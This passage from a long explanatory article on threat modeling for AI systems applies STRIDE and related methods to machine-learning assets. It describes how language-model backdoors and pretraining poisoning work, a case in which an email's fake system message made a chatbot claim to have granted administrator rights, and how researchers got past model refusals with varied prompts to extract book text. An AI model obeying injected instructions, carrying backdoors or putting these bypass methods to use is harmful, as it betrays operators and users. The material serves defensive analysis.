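| Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced its output | Repudiation |
| Confidentiality | Running the model exposes nothing except its input and output | Information disclosure |
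| Availability | The model turns inputs into useful outputs that differ clearly from random noise | Denial of service |
| Authorization | Only authorized parties can send the model inputs and receive the outputs | Elevation of privilege |

Most of these definitions describe a model and its outputs, but many of the assets are data. The definition of authenticity, for example, does not literally apply to a stream of training data, because no model produced the data. When Mauri and Damiani apply authenticity to such a stream, they use the ordinary meaning, that each party is who it claims to be. Only the definition of integrity clearly covers data throughout the lifecycle.

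### A stricter test for confidentiality

The short definition of confidentiality allows the model to expose its inputs and outputs, but an attacker might work out a training record from those alone. Mauri and Damiani therefore add a formal version.

Let *f* be the training set, a list of labeled records, and let *F* be the model trained on it. For any record *e* in *f*, let *F′* be a model trained on the same set with *e* replaced by a random record *r*. The training set is confidential if an observer can infer the same information about *e* from *F* as from *F′*. Since *F′* was trained without *e*, it can reveal information about *e* only through general patterns in the other data. Anything more that *F* reveals comes from the record itself.

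Mauri and Damiani give the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which answers a query by finding the closest training record and returning its label. The training set is part of such a model, so any outside service that runs the model receives the whole set.

A tiny model of this kind might predict faults from a component's temperature using three training records: 20°C and 50°C, both labelled healthy, and 80°C, labelled faulty. A service that runs the model can read the third record directly. A person who can only send queries can discover that the prediction changes at 65°C, halfway between the second and third records. If they already know about the record at 50°C, they can work out that the faulty one is at 80°C. If the faulty record is replaced with a random one, say 35°C and healthy, the new model predicts "healthy" at every temperature. Its predictions then reveal nothing about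 a fault at 80°C, so the original training set fails the test.

No useful model could pass this test if it were applied strictly. If replacing one record never made a difference to an observer, a team could replace every record in turn with a random one, and the last model would look the same as the first. The first model would then have learned nothing from its data. In the 2021 paper, Mauri and Damiani call the property "an achievable goal" and cite work on differential privacy, which allows a small, measured difference between the two models. Their own definition allows no difference, so a team using it would have to decide how much leakage to accept.

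Oddly, they don't then apply confidentiality to training sets. Their table assigns only authenticity and integrity to labelled data, and only integrity and availability to validation and augmented data, although the formal definition of confidentiality is supposed to cover them too. Attacks that recover training data appear in other rows, such as the one for deployed models, so a team that looked up only its training set would miss them.

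### The solar plants

Mauri and Damiani tried the method on a system from TOREADOR, a research project funded by the European Union. Lightsource, a large European renewable energy company, wanted to predict hardware failures at its solar plants. The system works like this:

1. Sensors at a plant send readings, such as power, to a data logger, a card that signs the data.
2. The logger forwards the readings to Lightsource.
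3. A program at Lightsource pre-processes them and removes metadata, which for a plant can include its location. It skips the removal for training data, which has only dummy metadata.
4. Lightsource streams the data to the TOREADOR platform, which uses it to train a model or predict failures.
5. The predictions go back to Lightsource, where employees view them on a dashboard and plan maintenance.

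An expert marks the assets on a diagram of this system, chooses the security properties that each one needs, and reads off the threats. The 2021 paper lists nine assets:

| Asset | Threats |
|---|---|
| Excess raw data | Spoofing, tampering |
| Raw data (stream) | Spoofing, tampering |
| Raw data (batch) | Spoofing, tampering, elevation of privilege |
| Training data (stream) | Spoofing, tampering |
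| Training and validation data (stream) | Spoofing, tampering, repudiation, elevation of privilege |
| Input data (stream) | Spoofing, tampering, repudiation |
| Model parameters and hyperparameters (training settings) | Tampering, repudiation |
| Predictions (stream) | Spoofing, tampering, repudiation, denial of service |
| Predictions (batch) | Spoofing, tampering, denial of service, elevation of privilege |

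Tampering threatens all nine assets and information disclosure threatens none. The lack of disclosure threats is surprising, since Lightsource runs a program to remove identifying details before the data leaves. Mauri and Damiani may have thought this program dealt with the problem, but threat models normally record a threat even when there's a mitigation for it, so that somebody checks that the mitigation works.

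The next step is to draw a threat tree, which starts with a threat and branches into the ways it could happen. For the training stream, the spoofing tree covers an attacker who poses as the TOREADOR model to Lightsource, or as Lightsource to the model. Mauri and Damiani note that this is a standard problem for systems spread over several platforms. If Lightsource's users have only a username and password, an attacker might get in by cracking or phishing one.

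The tampering tree has more to do with machine learning. In one branch, the attacker injects false records that never came from Lightsource. In the other, the attacker flips the labels on genuine records, so that readings from a failing component count as healthy. The expert can delete the first branch because the data loggers sign each record, and an injected record would lack a valid signature. The second branch has to stay because Lightsource adds the labels after the loggers have signed the readings, so an attacker can flip a label without invalidating the signature.

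This finding suggests that Lightsource could fix the problem by signing each record again together with its label. That would stop anyone from flipping labels between Lightsource and TOREADOR, but not someone who can interfere with the labelling itself. The first branch may not be completely safe either. A signature shows which logger sent a reading, not that the reading is true, so an attacker who heats a sensor can still get a false value signed. Mauri and Damiani also don't explain how TOREADOR can check the signature if pre-processing at Lightsource has changed the readings.

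The asset table probably helped here. Ordinary STRIDE would have prompted the expert to consider tampering with the stream, but the table's entry for labelled data specifically lists flipped labels as a failure. The expert still had to know where in the system the labels come from.

### DREAD scores

Mauri and Damiani rank the threats with DREAD, an older method designed to complement STRIDE. A team scores each threat from 1 to 10 on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then averages the scores.

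| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing, training stream | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 4.0 |
| Tampering, training stream | 7 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Tampering, trained model | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.2 |

All three count as medium risks. The two threats to the training stream differ by only two points out of 50, so changing a single score by three points could reverse their order. At least one score is also hard to justify, because Mauri and Damiani write that spoofing may lead to tampering but give spoofing the lower score for damage.

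They admit that DREAD can give inconsistent results because its ratings are subjective, and they use it only as a quick first assessment. They don't report how many people chose the scores or whether those people agreed. They also suggest that the FMEA severity could set a minimum for the DREAD score, which might make the two assessments more consistent, but they don't show this in the case study.

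Bitton, Maman and colleagues took more care over scoring in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021). They asked eight experts to compare attack features in pairs, for example by judging which of two kinds of access is harder to obtain. Experts whose answers were too inconsistent had to revise them. The group's agreement was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Bitton and colleagues count anything above 0.6 as strong.

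Some evasion and model extraction attacks scored highest because they need little more than queries. Poisoning scored fairly low because the attacker has to write to the training set. Two years earlier, Marshall and colleagues at Microsoft had called poisoning the greatest threat in machine learning, so agreement among eight experts doesn't mean that other experts would agree. The scores also describe attacks in general, and poisoning should rank higher for a model that trains on whatever the public uploads, because an attacker can write to its training set quite easily.

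### What counts as availability

Security engineers normally call a service available if it runs and answers in time. Mauri and Damiani instead require useful outputs, and say the boundary a model learns between categories should be "essentially correct". By this definition, almost any serious loss of accuracy is a denial of service, whatever caused it.

Their table even lists denial of service as the threat to a project's requirements, though they concede that nobody has reported a direct attack on requirements. Their evidence is about legal liability for defective requirements, including those for medical diagnosis models. A bad specification can ruin a model, but a team that reads "denial of service" will probably think of traffic floods and extra servers, which won't help it write a better specification.

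The definition also leaves out time, which may explain why Mauri and Damiani's 2022 paper puts an energy-latency attack in the tree for tampering, even though it also lists denial of service as a threat to the trained model in the solar case. In their example, someone with remote access to the platform moves the model from a graphics processor to a slower ordinary processor. Response time doubles, and the predictions are out of date when they arrive.

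This attacker changes how the system runs, so tampering is a reasonable name for the method, though the harm is a loss of availability in the ordinary sense. The label makes much less sense for energy-latency attacks that use only specially chosen inputs, because these attacks alter nothing in the system. Elsewhere in the same paper, Mauri and Damiani write that a software library needs availability so that it can finish its task "within the deadline". If they had included time in the main definition, the slow model would clearly have counted as denial of service.

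### Relying on the tables

In the solar case, the expert mostly looks up threats in tables that Mauri and Damiani had already filled in, instead of doing a new FMEA. This is much quicker, but the result then depends on the tables, which have several errors or gaps. The general entry for raw data omits integrity, although one of the attacks it lists modifies raw data. The solar table does include integrity for raw data, so the expert must have departed from the general entry. The entry for a model's outputs omits confidentiality, although the only attack it lists is eavesdropping.

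For deployed models, the table lists all six properties and all six threats, followed by a single list of attacks that includes evasion, model inversion and membership inference. It doesn't show which attack violates which property. The standard STRIDE table also assigns all six threats to every process, so this table is no worse, but it offers no extra help with the attacks that need only queries, which are the hardest to classify using STRIDE.

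There is also little evidence for the method. In *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) criticize the method for its manual mapping and for an evaluation that used one case and no users. Mauri and Damiani applied the method themselves to a system from a project they knew, so the case shows that it can produce a sensible analysis when its inventors use it. It doesn't show whether other people would find the same threats, or more threats than they would with ordinary STRIDE.

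Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss, whose *ADMIn* sorts attacks by whether they target the dataset, the model or the input, object that starting from assets suits developers and vendors better than organizations that buy AI software. The objection is fair for STRIDE-AI, since a customer can't examine the validation data behind a product it bought. Mauri and Damiani themselves say that much of what an attacker can target may be beyond the reach of the organization using the system. But a later method from Intel starts from assets and still deals with this problem.

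### Other lists of assets

Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, designed their method at Intel with AI agents in mind. They list eight types of asset: inputs, outputs, details about outputs (such as confidence scores), datasets, model parameters, hyperparameters, and the criteria and results of validation or monitoring. The main asset-based methods differ both in what they list and in how much of STRIDE they keep:

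| Method | Assets | Threat categories |
|---|---|---|
| Mauri and Damiani | Six groups, covering the lifecycle from requirements to maintenance | All six from STRIDE |
| Bitton and colleagues | 15 parts of a production system, such as the model repository and the data labelling process | Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service |
| Von der Assen and colleagues | 72 diagram symbols, based on a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency | Threats from existing catalogues instead of STRIDE |
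| Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues | Eight types | Nine capabilities, grouped under confidentiality, integrity and availability |

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues replace the question of which threat applies with the question of how much control an attacker could get over an asset. They describe that control with nine capabilities:

| Property | Capability | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Inspect | Read the whole asset |
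| Confidentiality | Partially inspect | Read part of it |
| Confidentiality | Indirectly inspect | Infer something about it from its use or effects |
| Confidentiality | Monitor | See whether the system uses it, and how often |
| Integrity | Make arbitrary changes | Change any part of it |
| Integrity | Make limited changes | Change only some of it, or only within constraints |
| Integrity | Influence | Affect it indirectly, usually through another asset |
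| Integrity | Contribute | Add data without being able to read the rest |
| Availability | Withhold | Prevent access to it |

"Contribute" is the most useful addition. Someone who controls the description of an agent's tool can add text to the agent's prompt without seeing the user's request, which can be enough for prompt injection. "Indirectly inspect" covers someone who copies a model by querying it. Both capabilities can be identified without deciding whether the attacker had permission, which STRIDE's own definitions often require.

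The team first lists the capabilities an attacker could gain over each asset, then compares them with the minimum each known attack needs. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that rejects extremist advertisements. An attacker wants to plant a backdoor that makes the classifier accept any advertisement with a faint pattern in it. The attacker has to contribute to the training data, by adding harmless advertisements that contain the pattern, and make limited changes to an input, by putting the pattern on an extremist advertisement. If the attacker can't submit advertisements, perhaps because the space is too expensive, the attack fails.

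When researchers discover a new attack, the team only has to work out what it requires and compare that with the existing list. For an external dataset or model, the team writes down which capabilities an attacker might already have had over it, and why. The team might trust a widely studied model from a large company more than one from an anonymous account. This largely answers the objection from Kumar and colleagues, though a supplier's reputation is fairly weak evidence that nobody has tampered with a model.

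### Assets for agents

The eight asset types and nine capabilities work less well for the Intel method's example of an agent, an assistant that writes, compiles and debugs Rust programs. Its assets include command-line access and credentials for a private registry of software packages, which don't clearly belong to any of the eight types.

One attack on this agent is dependency confusion. The attacker publishes a malicious package with the same name as one of a company's internal packages, then gets the agent to add the internal package to a project. The agent doesn't specify the private registry, so the build tool downloads the public package and the attacker's code runs inside the project.

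Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues would need a capability for running a build to describe this attack, but none of the nine capabilities involves running something. STRIDE covers the attack better. Passing off one package as another is spoofing, and getting an outsider's code to run inside a company's project is elevation of privilege. A team that goes through all six categories would have a prompt for each part of the attack.

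Two designs for agent software list assets that better reflect what an agent can do. *OpenClaw PRISM* (2026) treats the privilege of running tools as an asset, along with hidden instructions, secrets, configuration files and audit records. *Agentao* (2026) lists files, credentials, memory, external services, tool results and audit logs. Both include the records a team would need to address repudiation, another category that the Intel method drops.

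Listing the privilege of running tools as an asset only partly solves the problem, because the team still needs to know what could go wrong with it. Asking whether someone could gain this privilege without authorization is more useful than asking whether an attacker could read, change or withhold it. A team is more likely to ask the first question if elevation of privilege is still on its list of threats.

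## Are poisoning and evasion tampering, spoofing or something else?

A team can use a list of assets to see that an attacker might reach its training set or its model's inputs, but it must still classify the threat. Poisoning and evasion both make a model give wrong answers, poisoning by changing what the model learns and evasion by exploiting what it has already learned. Tampering suits poisoning when the attacker alters someone else's stored data, but not when the attacker publishes bad data and the trainer chooses to collect it. No single category suits evasion, because the best one depends on who supplied the input and what the system does with the model's answer.

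### How poisoning works

Anyone who supplies training examples for a model can influence its weights. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to make particular mistakes. Marshall and colleagues give the example of someone who submits a legitimate antivirus program as a sample of malware. A detector trained on that sample may learn to flag the program, and customers then lose their antivirus protection.

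Indiscriminate poisoning makes the model worse in general. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment on a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Adding malicious records at a rate of 8% changed the dose by about 75% for half the patients.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how this kind of damage grows in language models. They trained pairs of models, one on clean text and one on text with a poisoned share *ε*, and compared their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed *Cε^a*, where *C* and *a* are constants for a given model and amount of training. They prove that if training responds smoothly to the poison, *a* should normally be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. In their experiments, *a* wasn't a whole number.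 The explanation they propose gives values below 2, which would make small amounts of poison more harmful than if *a* were 2.

To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds training examples that pair a trigger with the desired behavior. Ordinary examples don't contradict the pairing because the trigger rarely appears in them. An attacker can also build the backdoor into a pretrained model that other people download. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) treats these attacks as parts of one pipeline, in which poisoning corrupts the data, the weights store the resulting backdoor, and the supply chain delivers the weights to victims.

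### How much poison a backdoor needs

Earlier experiments gave the attacker a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is a huge amount of text, so the attack looked impractical. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the attacker needs a fixed share.

The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, which produced 72 models.

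Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues added the trigger to 300 ordinary passages and measured how much the perplexity of the model's output rose. A rise of more than 50 indicated clearly degraded text.

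With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents weren't enough. The attack still worked as the 250 documents' share of the training tokens fell more than twentyfold, from 0.0035% for the smallest model to 0.00016% for the largest. It was weakest on the smallest model, which finished with a rise of about 240, compared with roughly 400 to 500 for the others, according to charts from Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study.

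The pattern also held for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues taught a chatbot to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. A given number of poisoned examples worked about as well with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

Writing gibberish is a simple behavior, though, and the leading models have far more than 13 billion weights. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survives the training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, with a trigger that switched the model from English to German, further clean training slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic also argues that attackers are limited less by the number of documents they need than by the difficulty of getting a chosen page into the training data, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make it longer.

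Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on a public web page would reach a training set. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a web archive that many trainers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In simulations, 71.9% of injected comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those then survived filtering. Multiplying the three percentages gives a success rate of about 0.13% per page, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is feasible with automated commenting. The real success rate may be lower, because Graf and colleagues didn't post on live sites and couldn't see all of the sites' bot defences.

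They also tested how such comments affect a model, using text that favored one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When this text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, a model with 1.3 billion weights preferred the favored company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Clean fine-tuning removed most of the effect, bringing the figures to 54.0% and 51.3%.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, produced a more durable backdoor. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for models with up to 4 billion weights, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The trigger, a file path containing the word "anthropic", could appear in a user's own request and was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. For 92.7% of the triggered prompts,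 the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. It never did so on a standard set of ordinary prompts.

Larger models kept less of the poison's effect after clean fine-tuning in Graf and colleagues' study, but more of it in Hu and colleagues' study, where the smallest agent issued the command for only 13.1% of triggered prompts. The two studies planted different behaviors and used different later training, so it's hard to say what would happen in a much larger model.

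Hu and colleagues also needed far more than 250 documents. Their usual poisoning rate of 0.1% amounts to about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and a different trigger, a string of rare punctuation marks, the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% at the usual rate. A team would therefore be wrong to treat 250 as a general threshold, but it also can't dismiss poisoning just because outsiders supply only a tiny share of its data.

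### Whose data does the attacker change?

Whether poisoning violates integrity, and so counts as tampering, depends on how the poison gets in.

| Route | Whose data changes | Closest STRIDE threat | Control that the threat suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a stored training set | The trainer's | Tampering | Write permissions, checksums |
| Breaking into a data supplier's site | The supplier's | Tampering, at the supplier | The supplier's access controls |
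| Buying an expired web address that a dataset lists | Only what the attacker now owns | Spoofing the former owner | Checking the source's identity |
| Posting comments on public pages | The site's, with its permission | None fits well | None |
| Swapping a model file during download | The supplier's | Tampering | A digital signature on the file |
| Supplying a model with a backdoor already in it | Only the attacker's | None fits well | None |

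Expired web addresses are a difficult case. Some datasets list the addresses of pictures and leave each trainer to download them, so an attacker who buys an expired address can put different pictures there. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, someone could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M for about $60. The dataset has about 400 million captioned images, so that would be about 40,000 of them.

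Spoofing describes the deception well, because the trainer believes that the pictures come from the former owner. But the usual control for spoofing is to check the source's identity, and the attacker would pass that check because they own the address. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, would reveal the swap if the dataset's makers had recorded one for each original picture. Checksums are a standard defence against tampering, so classifying the attack as tampering leads to the better control, even though spoofing is the more obvious label.

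Checksums don't protect against an attacker's comments, because the trainer copies the page accurately. The site invites the public to post, so nobody has changed anything without permission unless the attacker broke the site's rules by using bots. Mauri and Damiani's broader definition of integrity also rules out unauthorized additions, which might include the comments. But a trainer that collects pages from the whole web has arguably accepted contributions from anyone who can write on it.

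The defences that Graf and colleagues suggest depend on how far the trainer should trust each source. Trainers could filter comments separately from the main text, give less weight to pages where people can post without logging in, or compare copies of a page from different dates and flag new comments as riskier. "Tampering" can still remind a team to think about its training data, but the team should also ask who is allowed to contribute to it. Marshall and colleagues include almost the same question in their guide.

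Pretrained models raise a similar problem. Checking a signature reveals whether someone swapped a file on its way from an honest supplier. But if the supplier built in a backdoor, the signature is valid, the sender is genuine and the file is unaltered. Ordinary tests might miss the backdoor too. The poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained scored about as well on standard benchmarks as clean ones, averaging 58.5% compared with 58.3% at the largest size.

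In its analysis of a pedestrian detector, *SecMLOps* classifies compromised pretrained models as both spoofing of the supplier and tampering. It treats poisoned images the same way. Using both labels gives a team two useful sets of controls, but neither deals with a genuine supplier who is dishonest.

### How evasion works

A linear classifier is simple enough to show evasion with a few lines of arithmetic. It multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Suppose a malware detector measures three features of a file, with weights of 0.5, −0.25 and 1, and flags the file if the score is above zero. For a file with features 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, the score is:

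0.5 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3

The detector flags this file. To get it through, the attacker can lower the features with positive weights and raise the one with a negative weight. If each feature moves by the same amount *ε*, every move reduces the score, and the total reduction is:

*ε* × (0.5 + 0.25 + 1) = 1.75*ε*

The decision flips when 1.75*ε* is greater than 0.3, so *ε* has to be just over 0.171. With a shift of 0.172, the features become 0.428, 0.572 and −0.072, and the score is −0.001, so the detector lets the file through.

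In general, the shift needed in each feature is the score divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values. This sum grows with the number of features. With 1,000 features and an average absolute weight of 0.5, a score of 0.3 requires a shift of only 0.0006. An image can have many thousands of pixel values, so changes too small to see can have a large combined effect.

Neural networks can behave almost linearly over a small range, even though they aren't linear overall. An attacker who knows the network can calculate how its output responds to each pixel and use those numbers in place of the weights. *AI Product Security* (2023) describes a well-known result of this kind, in which a network classified a photograph of a panda as a "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after changes too small for a person to see. Halder and colleagues list local linearity as one of several proposed explanations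 for why such attacks work. Another is that networks rely on patterns that predict the right label but mean nothing to people.

The attacker may not need access to the network's weights. Marshall and colleagues note that an input altered to attack one model sometimes works against another, so an attacker can do all their experiments offline and leave no suspicious queries for the operator to notice.

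### Four ways to classify evasion

Evasion changes neither the weights nor the program. In the malware example, the detector calculates both scores correctly. Four STRIDE categories could still apply, and each implies a different victim and a different defence.

| Label | Property violated | Whose property it is | Control that the label suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the input | Integrity | The input's owner | Signatures, write permissions |
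| Spoofing a class or identity | Authenticity | The person or thing that the input imitates | Separate proof of identity |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | The operator who sets the permissions | Permission checks, limits on what the model's answer can trigger |
| Denial of service | Availability | The users who rely on the model | Rate limits, spare capacity |

**Tampering.** Researchers often say that evasion violates integrity, but they disagree about what has lost its integrity. Marshall and colleagues say the model's input has. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (2022), on mobile phone networks, says the model has, because it gives an incorrect output. This second reading has the same problem as Microsoft's taxonomy, which is that nobody has modified the model. It would also make every incorrect output a loss of integrity,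 even when there was no attack.

The input is a better candidate for tampering, but only if it belongs to someone other than the attacker. Altering a patient's X-ray in a hospital's files is clearly tampering, as Adam Shostack argued on the Shostack + Friends Blog. But an attacker who writes a malicious file has every right to edit it, and a signature would only prove that the file is still what the attacker wrote. Stickers on a stop sign are an intermediate case, because the attacker has no right to alter the sign but a passing car can't check whether anyone has.

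**Spoofing** fits very well when the model is used to recognize people. Siva Kumar and colleagues mention specially printed eyewear that fools face recognition. If the system identifies an intruder wearing it as an employee, the intruder has spoofed that employee, and asking for a badge as well would help. If the eyewear only prevents the system from recognizing the wearer, the wearer hasn't impersonated anyone.

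Spoofing a class is a looser idea, but it can be useful. Malware that a detector classifies as harmless resembles STRIDE's conventional example of a file disguised as part of Windows. A company could defend itself by running only programs signed by a known publisher, regardless of the detector's result. No similar check exists for the panda image because there is no identity to verify.

Microsoft's 2019 comparison of targeted evasion to **elevation of privilege** fits only when the model's answer grants permission to do something. *AI Product Security* similarly says that evasion can violate confidentiality if the model authorizes access. An intruder who fools a face recognition lock gains entry to a building, but someone who makes an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon gains no new permission. Even when the category is doubtful, it suggests a useful control, which is to limit what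 a single answer from the model can trigger.

**Denial of service** is usually the weakest of the four, because evasion makes the model wrong about the attacker's own inputs while everyone else still gets normal answers. *AI Product Security* gives a virus that slips past a malware check as a violation of availability, but the virus does its damage afterwards and might steal files instead of stopping a service. Marshall and colleagues give a better example, in which trolls use certain words until a moderation model bans those words, and the ban then shuts out legitimate users whose names match. Rate limits can slow an attacker who needs many attempts, but they can't stop one who already has a working input.

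A team could reasonably record the attack as evasion, then choose the STRIDE category by asking what a wrong answer would let the attacker do. That would be spoofing and elevation of privilege for a face recognition lock, and tampering for someone else's X-ray. None of the four labels would lead a team to make the model harder to fool, so the team has to remember to do that separately.

Giving each STRIDE category a single attack can also leave out evasion. *STRIDE-AI*, a 2026 framework, assigns poisoning to tampering and impersonation of a model to spoofing. Its table has no entry for evasion, although the framework recommends a software toolkit for testing models against evasion.

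### Ordinary spoofing

Machine learning systems also face spoofing in its usual sense, where one party pretends to be another. *STRIDE-AI* gives the example of a website that claims to offer free access to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and records the confidential code that people paste into it. The site could pass each request on to the real model, so good answers don't prove that it is genuine. A company can reduce this risk by giving staff a list of approved services and checking that their software connects to the right addresses.

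Attackers also target sensors. *OntoSecAI* cites a review that places sensor spoofing in the data preprocessing stage, separately from poisoning and adversarial attacks. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) includes a case in which attackers hijacked the camera input to a face recognition system. If a camera signs its images, the system can reject a forged feed from another device. But as with the solar plant's signed readings, a signature doesn't stop someone from deceiving the real sensor, for instance by wearing special glasses. A team therefore needs to consider forged feeds and evasion separately, even though an attacker could send an adversarial image through a forged feed.

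An attacker can also pose as a data supplier, a threat identified in the solar plant case. Authenticating both ends of the connection stops an impostor, but doesn't stop a genuine supplier from sending mislabelled data.

Agents need the same protection when they take instructions or data from one another. A malicious program could claim to be a company's purchasing agent and ask the payments agent to settle an invoice. Giving each agent its own cryptographic key would let the payments agent's software reject the request. But a key only proves which agent sent a message, so the poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues built would pass the check because they are genuine agents with a backdoor inside them.

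Spoofing can also happen within the text that a model reads. In *STRIDE-AI*'s test of a customer service chatbot, an email contained a fake system message telling the chatbot to make the sender an administrator, and the chatbot replied that it had done so. The fake message imitated the operator, so the attack can fairly be called spoofing, although *STRIDE-AI* classifies it as elevation of privilege. Checking the sender's address wouldn't have prevented it, since the email could have come from a real customer.

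## When does querying a model count as information disclosure?

Querying a model counts as information disclosure when its answers, even correct ones, let someone learn what they had no permission to know. This applies even if they had permission to ask every question. The definition clearly covers private training records and confidential weights. It's much less clear whether it covers a company training its own model on the answers from another company's model, because the other company intended its customers to read those answers.

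### Direct and inferred disclosure

In direct disclosure, an attacker obtains the secret itself, for example by copying a weights file from a badly configured server. Access control can prevent this, since only the inference service and a few engineers need to read the file. In inferred disclosure, which has its own category in Microsoft's severity rules, the attacker works out the secret from permitted queries and answers, without access to the file.

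Access control determines who can send a query, but not what they can infer from the answer. An operator can block a suspected attacker, but one with an ordinary account may look like any other customer. To prevent inferred disclosure, the operator has to make the answers reveal less by returning less detail, limiting the number of queries, or training the model so that no single record affects it much.

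Disclosing a model can lead to disclosure of its training data. Many attacks on training data work better when the attacker has the whole model, as Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). An attacker who steals the weights file can run the model as often as they like, because the operator's query limits no longer apply.

### Learning about the training data

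Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' records and lets outside doctors query it. The table applies definitions from Microsoft's current classification to this example, but groups together reconstruction and model inversion, which overlap.

| Attack | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Alice's record | Whether the record is in the training set |
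| Attribute inference | Part of Alice's record | The missing part, such as a diagnosis |
| Property inference | No particular record | A fact about the whole set, such as the share of patients with HIV |
| Model inversion and training data reconstruction | Sometimes only a label, such as a name | Private features, or a copy of whole records |

Membership inference works because models often fit their training examples more closely than new ones. If the model is 99% confident about Alice's outcome but only about 80% confident about those of similar patients, her record was probably in the training set.

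The attacker can easily be wrong, though. Suppose a test flags 80% of the records in the training set and 10% of all others. If the attacker checks 10,000 patients and 100 of them are in the set, the test flags 80 members and 990 non-members, so only 7% of the flagged patients are members. If half of the 10,000 were in the set, 89% of the flagged patients would be members. Whether an attacker reaches the sufficient confidence that Microsoft's rule requires therefore depends on whom the attacker checks as well as on the model.

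In **attribute inference**, the attacker can try each possible value for a missing field and see which one makes the model most confident about an outcome they already know. This is hard to distinguish from ordinary learning. A model that links smoking to lung disease lets people guess about any smoker's lungs, including smokers whose records weren't in the training data. Microsoft's example of attribute inference doesn't separate the two cases, but Mauri and Damiani's confidentiality test would, because it replaces one record and checks whether an observer can still infer the same things.

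The attack names can also cause confusion. Marshall and colleagues illustrate membership inference with an example in which researchers predicted a patient's main procedure from details such as age, gender and hospital. Under Microsoft's later definitions, that is closer to attribute inference.

**Property inference** can reveal a fact about the training data as a whole without exposing any individual. For example, an attacker can estimate the share of HIV patients in a hospital model's training data by training several models on data with different shares and seeing which one the hospital's model most resembles.

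Model inversion often works by hill climbing. To reconstruct a face from a face recognition model, the attacker submits a random image and notes the model's confidence that the image shows the target. The attacker then makes small changes to the image, keeps those that raise the confidence, and repeats until the image resembles the target. If a label covers thousands of people, the result may be a blend that reveals little about any of them.

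Membership inference can count as information disclosure because the fact that a record is in the training set can itself be confidential. If a clinic trains a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who learns that Alice's record is in the training set also learns her diagnosis. STRIDE's definition of information disclosure includes this case, since it covers any information that someone isn't authorized to see. Marshall and colleagues called membership inference a privacy issue because "the training data itself is not being disclosed", which is a weak reason when membership alone can reveal a diagnosis. They may have been right that privacy staff should handle the response, but a team can still record the threat as information disclosure.

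### Memorized text

Language models sometimes memorize parts of their training data closely enough to repeat them. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of this on four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue exactly as in the original. If a model did this reasonably well, they kept asking for more, often hundreds of times.

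Two of the models refused the first request, so the researchers sent many variations of it, with changes such as odd capitals and swapped characters, until one worked. These are the best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Variations needed | Share of the book extracted | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
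| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The settings differed between models, so the table doesn't rank their security. All four models are now old. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorized, but most of their experiments recovered 10% of the book or less.

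Only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words counted as extracted, which a model is extremely unlikely to produce by chance. A successful extraction is therefore also strong evidence of membership in the training data, because a model can memorize only text it was trained on. In a check using a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended, the first step of the extraction failed on all four models.

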